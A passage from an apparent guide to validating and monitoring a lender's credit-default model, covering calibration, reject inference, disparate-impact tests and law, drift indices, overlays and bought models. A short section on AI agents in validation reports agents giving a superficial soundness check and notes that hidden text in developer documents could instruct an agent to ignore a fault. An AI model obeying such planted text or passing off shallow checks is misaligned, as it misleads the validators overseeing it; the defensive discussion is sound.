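The figure of six standard deviations assumes that one borrower's default tells us nothing about another's. In reality, a factory closure or a recession can push many borrowers into default at once. If every pair of borrowers has a small correlation ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

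1 + (*n* − 1)ρ,

where *n* is the number of loans. With 10,000 loans, a correlation of only 0.001 multiplies the variance by 11 and raises the standard deviation from 20 to about 65. The gap of 120 is then less than two standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.01 the standard deviation is almost 200, and the gap is unremarkable.

If the lender lost money because the model is wrong, the developers should correct the model. But if June's borrowers were unlucky, a correction would make next year's predictions too high.

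Other months can help separate the two explanations. The developers' own test set of 40,000 loans, made from January to April 2025, contained 2,000 defaults. They had checked only the ranking, so the validator adds up the predicted probabilities and gets 1,600. The predictions were therefore too low by a similar proportion before June, so the problem is unlikely to be peculiar to that month's borrowers. A bad economy is still possible, because most of the repayment periods overlap and layoffs in late 2025 would have hit both sets of borrowers. The validator can compare regions that had layoffs with regions that didn't, or check whether other lenders' default rates rose too.

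The 2024 change in collections policy is another possible cause, because the model was trained on loans made in 2023. The change would explain a lasting shortfall, and the developers could test this explanation by retraining the model on newer loans.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

*A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) defines validation as assessing how well a model generalises to new data "in the population of interest". The lender's model scores 200,000 applicants a year, but all the results so far concern approved borrowers, whom the lender already considered fairly safe. There are no outcomes to test for the 80,000 who are rejected.

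Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the data show only that the default rate among all applicants would be between 3.1% and 43.1%. The lower figure (0.6 × 5.2%) applies if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and the higher figure applies if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but every narrower estimate depends on an assumption or on extra data.

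Some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may be able to show how they repaid. They are probably better risks than the other rejected applicants, since another lender accepted them, and their loans may have had different terms.

The validator could instead give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If people with a certain profile had a one-in-four chance of approval, each approved one counts four times. This fails when the lender uses a strict cut-off, because some profiles then have no approved applicants to reweight. It also fails if loan officers rejected people for reasons missing from the data, such as evasive answers on the phone, because the approved applicants would then be safer than the rejected ones they represent.

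A common alternative, *reject inference*, often uses one model to predict the outcomes of rejected applicants and then trains another on those predictions. Most of what this adds is the first model's assumptions, even though it can look like 80,000 extra cases.

The most convincing remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants who would normally be rejected. If the lender approves 400 and 48 default, the estimated default rate is 12%, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. At $4,000 each, the defaults cost $192,000, less what the lender earns from the other 352 loans. Defaults also hurt the borrowers, so the lender should keep these loans small. If it leaves out the riskiest applicants, as it probably should, it still won't know how often they would default.

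Hospitals have a related problem. When a warning system flags a patient as being in danger, doctors treat the patient, and the treatment may work. The records then show a patient who never became seriously ill, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

### Differences between groups

The validator next scores the past year's applications with version 3.2 and approves the safest 60%. Suppose 174,000 applicants belong to group A and 26,000 to group B. The model approves 62% of group A and 46.5% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75.

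A common benchmark is 0.8, from the 1978 US employment guidelines that the U.S. Department of Labor and other agencies have used to judge hiring tests. Under this *four-fifths rule*, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests adverse impact. Group B would reach the benchmark at an approval rate of 49.6%, which would take about 800 more approvals a year.

A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove that the lender discriminates, because group B may have more missed payments or lower incomes, and the model may measure those correctly. A ratio above 0.8 can still hide a large disparity. Approval rates of 95% and 85% give a ratio of 0.89, although the lender rejects the second group three times as often. The ratio also ignores sample size. With 50 applicants in group B instead of 26,000, an observed ratio of 0.75 would be compatible with true ratios from about 0.53 to 0.97.

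So the ratio is mainly a reason to look further. The validator should compare predicted and actual defaults within each group. If the model predicts a 6% default rate for some members of group B and only 4% of them default, it overstates their risk, and modelling error causes part of the gap. If the predictions are equally accurate for both groups, the gap comes from differences in the applicants' recorded finances. Those differences may reflect past discrimination, and the lender may still want to address them, but recalibrating the model won't help.

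The validator can also look for a version of the model that does nearly as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Suppose the developers drop "years at current address", which counts against renters. The AUC falls from 0.720 to 0.718, and the approval rates become 61.6% and 49%, a ratio of almost 0.80. About 650 more people in group B get loans and the loss of accuracy is barely measurable, so the lender would need a good reason to keep the variable.

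American lenders generally may not ask applicants for ordinary consumer loans about their race, so validators often estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are wrong for many individuals, which can make a real gap between racial groups look smaller or larger than it is.

### The law on unequal effects in American lending

*Disparate impact* is the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others without a legitimate justification. A claimant does not have to prove that the lender intended this effect. For decades, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law against discrimination in lending, recognised disparate impact claims.

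The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed this in April 2026, stating in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The change has been in force since 21 July, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. Fair-housing organisations and others sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and both sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October, which their lawyers describe in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

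Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. In 2015 it allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders face a legal risk that the example lender may not.

State law matters more than it used to. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to stop them (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill to step up the state's own enforcement.

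Even the four-fifths rule has an uncertain future in employment law, where it began. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of job discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

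The lender should ask a lawyer which rules apply in each state where it lends. The validator has good reasons to run the tests anyway, because a gap between groups may be the first visible sign of a modelling error, as it was in the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. The courts may also restore the old rule while this model is still in use.

### Comparison with a simpler model

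The developers compared their 12-variable regression with a more complex model. The validator should compare it with a simpler one, because every variable adds something that can go wrong.

The validator can build a challenger model with four variables in a day, using the same training loans. On the June loans its AUC is 0.71, against 0.72 for the lender's model. Because both models score the same loans, the validator can measure the uncertainty of the difference directly, using a method called the bootstrap. The validator draws 10,000 loans at random from the June set, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs and records the difference, then repeats the process until there are 1,000 differences. Suppose the middle 95% of them run from −0.004 to 0.024. The lender's larger model may be better, but these loans don't establish that it is.

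A small advantage can still be worthwhile. The lender expects about 6,240 defaults a year, so a model that avoids 1% of them saves roughly $250,000. That might pay for the upkeep of eight more variables, and the model's owner should be able to show the calculation. If there is no measurable gain, the lender would be better off with the simpler model. In either case, it can keep the challenger as a fallback.

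The comparison has the same limitation described above. Each model would approve some people whom the lender rejected in June 2025, and nobody knows how those loans would have turned out.

### Testing the limits

Average results can hide small groups for which the model works badly. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* includes the search for such weak spots in outcome analysis, along with tests of how reliable the outputs are and how well they hold up when inputs are noisy.

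Suppose the validator divides the June loans into 50 segments by job type, region and age of credit history. Among 600 self-employed borrowers, the model predicts 30 defaults and 54 occur. The general shortfall explains part of the difference, since adjusting for it would raise the expected number to 39. The remaining gap of 15 is about 2.5 standard deviations. With 50 segments, chance alone would produce a gap that large in at least one of them nearly half the time, so this is not the strong evidence it would be if the validator had looked only at the self-employed. The validator should therefore check the self-employed again on a different month's loans.

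Noise tests measure how much decisions depend on small errors in the inputs. The validator changes each applicant's stated income by up to 5% in either direction and counts how many decisions change. If 240 out of 10,000 decisions change for the regression and 610 for the trees, the trees are more sensitive to such errors, and the lender would have to weigh that against their slightly better ranking.

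To test reliability, the validator can retrain the model on 200 random resamples of the training loans and score the same applicants each time. One applicant's predicted risk might stay between 4% and 5%, while another's ranges from 3% to 14% because few past borrowers resemble them. An underwriter should review the second applicant's case manually.

Some tests should try to break the model by giving it, for example, an income of zero, a credit file that fails to arrive, or a loan of $35,000, which is outside the range it was built for. For such inputs, a system that returns an error is usually safer than one that returns a plausible score.

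The validator should also work out how high the default rate would have to rise before the lending lost money. At the profit assumed earlier, the lender breaks even when 11.1% of all borrowers default, a little more than twice the June rate. People who know the lender's customers should judge whether a recession could double defaults, which is easier to discuss than a list of stressed coefficients.

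### Using AI in the review

Much of this work is writing code and comparing numbers, so validators have begun to give parts of it to AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes a team of agents that checks a credit model, with separate agents for replication, conceptual soundness and outcome analysis.

The logs in that paper include examples of what can go wrong. One agent listed the variables that most influenced the model, called them relevant to credit risk, and concluded that this supported the model's conceptual soundness. Almost any credit model would pass such a check, including one that mistakenly used future missed payments as an input. In another example, according to a comment on its code, an agent had failed to use the model's own prediction function.

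*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper didn't compare its validating agents with an ordinary scripted workflow, although it did compare its model-building agents with other solutions. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the benefit comes from the agents or from automating the tests. The 2026 paper proposes keeping a complete workflow that uses no language model, both as a fallback and as a control group, and authorising agents for one task at a time.

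The lender could test this by planting 20 errors in old models. If the scripts find 12 and the scripts plus an agent find 15, the agent has added three. The lender should also count false alarms, because each one takes up a validator's time.

The same paper says an agent must never gain the authority to waive a test or approve a model. It also treats the developers' documents as untrusted input, because text hidden in a file could instruct the agent to ignore a fault. This could happen even in a team of five, because developers paste in material from suppliers and websites.

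Rebuilding the scoring formula from the document is a good first task for an agent, because the validator can check the result against 1,000 known scores. Judging whether the target makes sense is less suitable, because the validator has no comparable way to check the answer.

### Writing the findings

A finding such as "calibration could be improved" will probably lead to nothing. The developers can agree with it and carry on. A useful finding states the fault, its severity and the evidence, names one person to repair it, and sets a date. For the lender's calibration problem, it might read:

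| Part | Validator's wording |
|---|---|
| Fault | Predicted default probabilities are too low |
| Severity | Medium: the ranking is unaffected, but forecasts or prices based on the probabilities would be wrong |
| Evidence | June 2025 loans: 400 defaults predicted, 520 actual. January–April 2025: 1,600 predicted, 2,000 actual |
| Possible cost | About $5.8 million a year in losses above the prediction |
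| Action | Find the cause and recalibrate; until then, nobody uses the probabilities for forecasts or prices |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Deadline | 31 October 2026 |
| Proof of repair | For loans made in July–September 2025, actual defaults are within 10% of the new prediction |

The lender needs to define severity, or the ratings will depend on who argues hardest. It could use "high" for faults that it must repair before using the model, "medium" for faults that it can contain with a restriction, and "low" for faults that can wait until the next planned change. On this scale, the live system's treatment of blank job histories is high, because it would give thousands of applicants the wrong score from the first day, while the unproven benefit of eight extra variables is low.

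Agreeing on the proof of repair, shown in the last row of the table, prevents a common argument over whether a finding has been fixed. Without that agreement, the developers may close the finding because they changed something, whether or not the change worked. The validator chose to test the repair on later loans because a recalibrated model will naturally fit the loans used to recalibrate it.

The report should also state what the validation could not establish. Camacho argues that validation is rarely perfect, so validators should report its risks together with the performance results. The lender's report should state next to "AUC 0.72" that the figure describes approved borrowers only, and that the default rate among the other 80,000 applicants is unknown. Otherwise, committee members will assume that the figure covers all applicants.

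The report ends with the validator's recommendation. Here, the validator recommends approving the model for ranking applicants once the lender has repaired the live system, with the restriction on using the probabilities. If the head of data science thinks the "medium" rating is too harsh, the report can include that objection beside it.

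## Approval, changes and monitoring in use

On 24 August 2026 the example lender's credit risk committee meets to decide on version 3.2 of the default model. The validator has recommended approval with conditions.

### Approve, restrict or refuse

If the committee approved version 3.2 unconditionally, the lender would start using it despite the live system's known error with blank job histories. Refusing it may be no safer, because the lender would keep using version 3.1, which may have the same faults or worse ones. The committee should therefore compare version 3.2 with whatever the lender would use in its place. For a new product with no earlier model, that would be the underwriters' judgment, which also has an error rate.

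Approval with conditions suits this case, provided that somebody checks each condition by a set date:

| Condition | Who checks it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The live system fills blank job histories with five years, as the training code does | Validator, by rescoring 1,000 applications | Before release on 1 September |
| Nobody uses the probabilities for forecasts or prices | Chief risk officer, from access logs | Monthly, until the recalibrated model passes |
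| The developers find the cause of the low probabilities and recalibrate | Validator, on later loans | 31 October |

The committee should also decide now what happens if the developers miss the October deadline. For example, the approval could lapse on 30 November unless the committee votes again. Otherwise the ban on using the probabilities may remain in place for years while people gradually forget it. The PRA expects banks to report significant weaknesses to owners, users, validators and senior managers.

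### How temporary exceptions become permanent

An exception allows a use that the normal rules would forbid. For the PRA, exceptions include using a model without approval or validation, using it outside its purpose, and continuing to use it despite persistent breaches of its performance limits. The PRA expects exceptions to be temporary and senior managers to support them.

Sometimes an exception is clearly sensible. If criminals find a new way to steal from the lender's customers, waiting 15 working days for a new fraud model to be reviewed could cost more than using a mediocre one. SR 26-2 allows such exceptions if the bank adds controls. The lender could release the model the same day under a 30-day exception, but apply it only to payments above $500 and have a person check every blocked payment.

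The collections team's unapproved use of the default score is a more typical exception. The committee lets the team continue for 90 days while a data scientist builds something better. When the permission expires, the data scientist is busy with another project and nobody has complained, so the committee renews it. After the third renewal, the team has forgotten how it used to sort the accounts, and stopping would now disrupt its work.

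Renewing an exception takes one signature, while a proper replacement takes perhaps 20 days of work. If the committee renews four times out of five, a 90-day exception that was meant to be short lasts 450 days on average (90 ÷ 0.2).

The lender can reverse the incentive by making each renewal harder to get than the last. The committee might grant the first 90 days and the chief executive a second period of 45 days, while only the board could grant anything longer. A monthly list of open exceptions, sorted by age, would show the board which ones have become permanent in practice. The software should warn users well before it cuts off access, because an exception that expires without a replacement can cause a new emergency.

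### Which changes need a new review

OSFI expects a review when an institution changes a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting components. Read literally, that covers almost everything, since retraining a regression on one extra month of loans changes its parameters. But the size of the review can vary. The PRA ties it to how material the change is, and the lender might use this scale:

| Change | Review |
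|---|---|
| Rewording the underwriters' screen | A colleague checks it |
| Retraining with the same variables and method | Automated tests, with a validator reading any failures |
| Adding a variable or data source | Validator tests the affected parts; committee approves |
| New target, method, population or use | Full validation |
| Approving 65% of applicants instead of 60% | Owner and committee decide; validator checks the extra applicants' risk |

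The change in the last row is easy to overlook because the model's code stays the same. But the additional 10,000 borrowers a year would all come from a group whose repayment the lender has rarely observed.

Frequent retraining strains any rule that sends every version to a validator. Twelve reviews of 15 days each would take 180 working days a year, more than the 120 the lender planned for all its models. The practical solution is to review the retraining procedure once, including its variables, data window and method, and then let software release each new version that stays within set limits. The release software that already checks the inventory could require that:

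- all 12 coefficients keep their signs
- the AUC on a frozen set of past loans is no more than 0.01 below the current version's
- predicted defaults are within 10% of actual defaults on the newest loans with known outcomes
- no more than 2% of decisions differ from the current version's, and no more than 5% from those of the last version a validator reviewed

The last limit is needed because small changes add up. If each monthly version changes 1.5% of decisions, every version passes the 2% test, but after a year up to 18% of decisions could differ from those of the reviewed version. The PRA expects firms to retest models that adapt automatically when they have changed materially over time. Firms should compare outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes.

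A model may pass automated checks if a corrupted file enters both the new training data and the new test data, which is why one test uses a frozen set of loans. Developers under pressure may also loosen a limit that keeps blocking their releases. The lender should therefore give the validator control of the limits and treat any change to them as a change to the model.

### How often to retrain

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of records from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimated each child's chance of admission. They added up the probabilities for each day and compared the total with the number of children admitted, which gave an average error in beds. They tried nine retraining schedules and one model that they never retrained. Some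 of the results were:

| Retraining | AUC | Average daily error (beds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing. Retraining every three months did slightly worse than retraining every six, so the date of a retraining can apparently matter as well as the interval.

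The lender shouldn't copy the hospital's monthly schedule, because it waits 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaulted, while the hospital learns within a day whether it admitted a child. If the lender trains on a year of loans, monthly retraining replaces one-twelfth of the data with loans that are already a year old. Yearly retraining, with a calibration check in between, is probably enough unless something changes suddenly.

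### The population stability index

Drift can begin in the applicants or in how their characteristics relate to default. The lender can see the first kind quickly by comparing current scores with those from development. The usual measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share),

where the sum runs over bands of scores and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the developers cut the baseline loans into five equal bands:

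| Band | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 16% | 0.009 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 24% | 0.007 |
| Riskiest | 20% | 28% | 0.027 |
| **Total** | | | **0.084** |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these levels to a 1994 book by Lewis and calls them arbitrary. An index of 0.084 would pass under this rule, but if each band defaults at the rate the validator found in the June 2025 loans, the overall default rate rises from 5.2% to 6.2%, or about 1,200 more defaults a year.

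The index also does not indicate whether borrowers have become riskier or safer. If the shares in the table were reversed, so that 28% of borrowers were in the safest band, the index would still be 0.084, although the default rate would fall to 4.2%. Anyone who reports the index should show the shares beside it.

If every shift in the table were half as large, the index would fall to about a quarter of its value, 0.020, because it grows roughly with the square of the shift. The expected increase in defaults would fall only by half, to about 600 a year. A lender that wants a warning for a shift of that size needs an alert level near 0.02.

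### When calibration fails and the index stays quiet

The PSI uses only scores, not outcomes, so it can't detect a change in how often people with a given score default. For example, the validator divided the June 2025 loans into fifths. If the baseline bands had the same boundaries, the index would be exactly zero, even though 520 borrowers defaulted and the model had predicted 400.

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a US Veterans Health Administration model that estimates more than five million veterans' risk of dying or going to hospital within 90 days. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans who died or went to hospital fell from 3.8% after the 2016 scores to 3.0% after the 2020 scores, during the pandemic. The model went from being nearly right on average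 to overstating the risk by almost a quarter, which could not be detected from the average score alone.

An index of the scores can also miss changes in the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) trained a model on loans made in 2008 through LendingClub, an American online lender, and applied it to later loans. In 2009 the index was only 0.014 for the scores but above 0.50 for the inputs. By 2018 the score index had reached 0.759. Changes in different inputs can offset each other in a score, so the lender should also calculate the index for each of its 12 variables.

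### Sample size

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that people were using the index's fixed alert levels without considering how often they gave false alarms or missed changes. Even when two samples come from the same population, their shares differ slightly by chance. These differences can't cancel out because the index is never negative.

With *B* bands and samples of *n* and *m* people, the index approximately follows

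(1/*n* + 1/*m*) × χ²(*B* − 1)

if nothing has changed, a result that Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, used to check experiments at eBay. The chi-square distribution χ²(*B* − 1) has an average of *B* − 1. For ten bands and two samples of 200, the expected index is therefore 9 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09. About 35% of such comparisons would exceed 0.10 by chance alone. With two samples of 10,000, the expected index is only 0.0018, and an index of 0.01 would already be strong evidence of a change.

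Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 level in simulations with a fixed baseline. With ten bands and 50 borrowers, it signalled a rebuild in 24% of cases in which nothing had changed, which is a clear problem for small portfolios. With 500 borrowers and a real shift of 0.1, it signalled a rebuild in only 0.03% of cases. They count this as a failure too, which is debatable because the rule of thumb does not require a rebuild at 0.1.

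They suggest first deciding how far any band's share may move, then testing whether the data show a larger move. The alert level then depends on the sample size, and the tolerance is easier to discuss with managers than an index. If the lender allows a move of five percentage points and each band's default rate stays the same, the overall default rate can move by at most 1.3 points (0.05 times the sum of the five bands' default rates).

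### Late outcomes and early signs

The lender will not know the full default rate for loans made in September 2026 until September 2027. By then it will have made another 120,000 loans with the same model.

An early proxy shortens the wait. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 borrowers are usually at least 30 days late with a payment three months after their loan began. If 260 out of 10,000 September borrowers are late at that point, the lender has a warning by the end of December. It must compare loans of the same age, because a portfolio full of new loans looks healthy. It should also check every year that the proxy still predicts default, because a new text-message reminder, for example, might reduce early lateness without changing how many people eventually stop paying.

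Some signs of trouble appear on the day a model is used. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble, while records of patients' outcomes arrived too slowly to do so. Changes in how staff worked and recorded data were more closely associated with worse performance than changes in the patients were. For the lender, a jump in blank job histories from 3% of applications to 8% could mean that somebody has redesigned the form.

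### Setting alert levels

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but leave open which thresholds should prompt action, how often to review them and who is accountable. The lender could start with two levels for each measure:

| Measure | Available after | Owner investigates | Committee meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with blank job history | One day | 5% | 15% |
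| PSI of scores, five bands | One month | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Borrowers 30 days late, per 10,000 | Three months | 240 | 300 |
| Actual ÷ predicted defaults, once recalibrated | 12 months | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Alarm thresholds can also be based on a model's past performance. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) set its alarm for calibration error at roughly the 80th percentile of an unchanged model's results and its alarm for AUC at the 20th, so each would have sounded in about one past period out of five. If the two alarms were independent and the lender checked them monthly, at least one would sound in about four months of the year. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to an hour's review of the charts, but far too often if it leads to retraining the model.

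Monitoring more measures produces more false alarms. Checking 12 variables and the score every month means 156 tests a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about eight would give false alerts, and the model's owner would soon learn to ignore alerts. At a 1% rate, one or two would be false.

A performance measure can also fall even if the model has not become worse. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, PR-AUC fell from 0.881 over the first month to 0.777 over the whole year. PR-AUC depends on how common the outcome is, and the share of denied claims had fallen from 45% to 33%. The ordinary AUC fell by only 0.035. Reports should therefore show the outcome rate next to the performance measure.

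### When staff overrule the model

Suppose that in one year loan officers approve 600 people whom the default model would have rejected, and 90 of them default. Using the profits and losses assumed in the validation, the lender earns $255,000 on the 510 who repay and loses $360,000 on the 90 who default, so the officers' decisions lost it $105,000. If only 48 had defaulted, the lender would have made money on these loans, and the developers should then ask the officers what they had noticed about the applicants.

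The lender can't do the same calculation for applicants whom officers rejected against the model's recommendation, because those applicants never got loans. It can at least require officers to give a reason for each override and count how often each reason appears. If "seasonal worker, income understated" appears 200 times, the model probably needs a better income variable.

The PRA includes the analysis of overrides in monitoring, and OSFI lists excessive overrides among the reasons to retire a model. An override rate near zero may also be a concern, because the officers may have stopped reading the applications.

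### Overlays

An *overlay* is a manual adjustment to a model's output, made to correct a known weakness. Suppose a car factory closes in November and thousands of people in one region lose their jobs. The lender has no record yet of how such borrowers repay, so retraining the model won't help. The committee decides to multiply the odds of default by 1.5 for every applicant from that region, which raises a predicted risk of 6% to 8.7%.

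Applying the overlay is quick and reasonable, but it bypasses the tests the model had to pass. It raises the estimated risk of nurses and pensioners in the region as much as that of factory workers. If many of the region's residents belong to group B, the overlay may also widen the gap in approval rates. The validator should rerun the group comparison with the overlay applied.

The PRA changed its draft rules after consultation to acknowledge that adjustments are an important tool for managing risk. It still expects banks to justify each adjustment, have it independently reviewed, show results with and without it, and state when they will reduce or remove it. Here, the lender could remove the overlay once early lateness in the region has been close to the average for six months.

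Overlays, like exceptions, can become permanent, and they accumulate. Three successive increases of 10%, 15% and 20% raise a predicted risk by 52% in total, perhaps without any committee discussing an increase that large. The PRA wants prolonged use to trigger validation and repair. It also asks firms to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean the model itself is badly designed.

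### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A model's decisions affect the data that developers later use to retrain it. Suppose 5,000 loan applicants have just started new jobs, and 10% of them would default. The model rejects them all, but loan officers approve 200 who have large savings, and only eight of those default. The developers retrain the model on those loans, but it has no variable for savings, so it estimates a 4% default rate for everyone in a new job. The new version approves another 2,000 applicants in new jobs and predicts 80 defaults, but about 200 of them default.

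A model can also wrongly treat a group as risky. If nobody overrules it, the group gets no loans, and the lender never collects the repayment data that could correct the mistake. Fraud models have the same problem, because a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine. In hospitals, retraining on patients whom doctors treated after a warning could lead a model to treat the warning signs as harmless. A home-buying business such as the former Zillow Offers faces a different version of the problem, because owners are most likely to accept the offers that are too high.

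Monitoring won't reveal most of this, because it relies on the same incomplete outcome data. The lender should record which version scored each applicant, what it recommended, who overruled it and why, so that developers can see how each case entered the data. The small random sample of approvals that the validator suggested would address the problem more directly, and the lender would have to repeat it regularly.

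### How often models degrade in use

The best-known figure, that 91% of models degrade, comes from a study by Vela and colleagues, who tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that this figure is not an estimate of the share of deployed tools that will get worse.

Studies of models in real use are less common. Kopanitsa followed four hospital systems in one organisation and found that their performance did not stay at the level measured in validation. Calibration often worsened before ranking did. The sample was small, and the study excluded systems that staff had retrained.

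In the much larger veterans' model, Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. By 2020, however, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who died or went to hospital had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and there were about 18,000 more false alarms. The share fell mostly because deaths and hospital admissions became rarer overall. Flagged patients were 4.9 times as likely as the average veteran to die or go to hospital in the first period and 4.8 times as likely in the last, so the model ranked patients almost as well as before.

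Replays of past data show the same difference between ranking and calibration. In the Perth study, Williams and colleagues never retrained one model. Its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its daily error rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on patients admitted in Hong Kong in 2018. A model trained on ten-year-old data had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on data from the previous year. That is a small loss for a decade, but the comparison covers only ranking.

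The performance of lending and fraud models may decline faster, partly because criminals adapt. *PDx* (2025) reports that unchanged models performed significantly worse over time on three lending datasets. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a measure of fraud detection fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. Retraining helped in every period but did not stop the decline.

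These studies can't reliably show what percentage of deployed models drift, because most replay old data and researchers tend to pick cases where they expect drift. The results do support checking calibration more often than ranking, and checking both after any sudden change in the world, even if no check is due.

### Responding to a breach

OSFI expects institutions to plan in advance for a model that is unavailable, deteriorating or failing. Suppose 40% of applications arrive with a blank job history on a Saturday morning. The monitoring software alerts the owner, the owner's deputy and the underwriting manager on duty. Any of the three may switch the model off without asking permission, but only the chief risk officer may switch it back on. Stopping the model unnecessarily loses the lender a morning's business, but leaving a bad model running could lead to hundreds of wrong decisions before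 the committee meets.

The lender then needs a fallback. Deciding by hand won't work for long, because if each application takes half an hour, eight loan officers can handle only 128 of the 800 that arrive each working day. The validator's four-variable challenger is a better option, since its AUC was only slightly lower. However, it would also fail if it used the same broken field or credit-bureau file. In that case, the lender could return to version 3.1, if that version doesn't need the field, or tell applicants that their decisions will take longer. The lender should run the fallback for a morning every few months to find problems, such as a missing password, before it is needed.

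The right fix depends on the cause of the problem. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating each shift before deciding whether to retrain. If a broken application form is leaving fields blank, for example, retraining would only teach the model to expect blanks. When the problem is in the model itself, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a medical review, suggests starting with a simple recalibration and moving to partial or full retraining if that isn't enough.

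The lender also has to correct any wrong decisions it has already made. If the live system had misread blank job histories for 15 working days, about 360 applicants would have received wrong scores (800 × 15 × 0.03). The lender can use the stored inputs and version numbers to rescore them and offer a new decision to anyone it should have approved.

### Retiring a model

A model may need to be retired because it keeps breaching its limits, because the business has changed, or because it costs more than it is worth. OSFI expects institutions to tell everyone concerned before withdrawing a model. To find these people for the default model, its owner would start with the users listed in the inventory and then search the access logs for others.

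The lender could run the old and new models side by side for a month, with only the new one making decisions, and have a person review the applicants on whom the two models disagree most. It would then remove the old model's access to live data so that no forgotten program could keep using its scores. The owner should ask each team that used the old score to confirm that its work still runs without it.

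The lender should keep the code, data and documents at least until borrowers have repaid the last loans it approved using the model, about three years in this case, or longer if the law requires it. A customer may ask in 2029 why the lender refused a loan in 2026, and staff will need to run version 3.2 to find out.

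## Models bought from outside suppliers

Many organisations buy models instead of building them. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 74% of the American hospitals using predictive models in 2025 got some from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and 68% got some from another outside developer.

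A buyer typically receives a score, a manual and a page of test results. The supplier withholds the code, the training data and much of the method, and may update the model without telling the buyer. The example lender's validator could retrain the default model, read its coefficients and question its developers, but could do none of this with a bought model.

### Why the buyer stays responsible

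The Federal Reserve and OCC say that the principles of model risk management apply even if a bank never sees a supplier's code, data or methodology. They expect the bank to understand the model's design and development data, check its results and document any changes the bank makes to fit the model to its business. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies to bought models as well as internal ones. OSFI holds institutions accountable for their use of models and wants them to give each externally developed model its own risk rating. The EU's AI Act also places duties on deployers.

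This is reasonable because the buyer decides what the score is for, whom it applies to and where the cut-off lies, and also finds out what happened to the people scored. But a buyer that finds a fault usually can't repair it. It can only adjust the output, restrict the model's use or stop using it, so it is best to find faults before signing the contract.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gave each hospital patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model, a form of logistic regression, on records from three health systems, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

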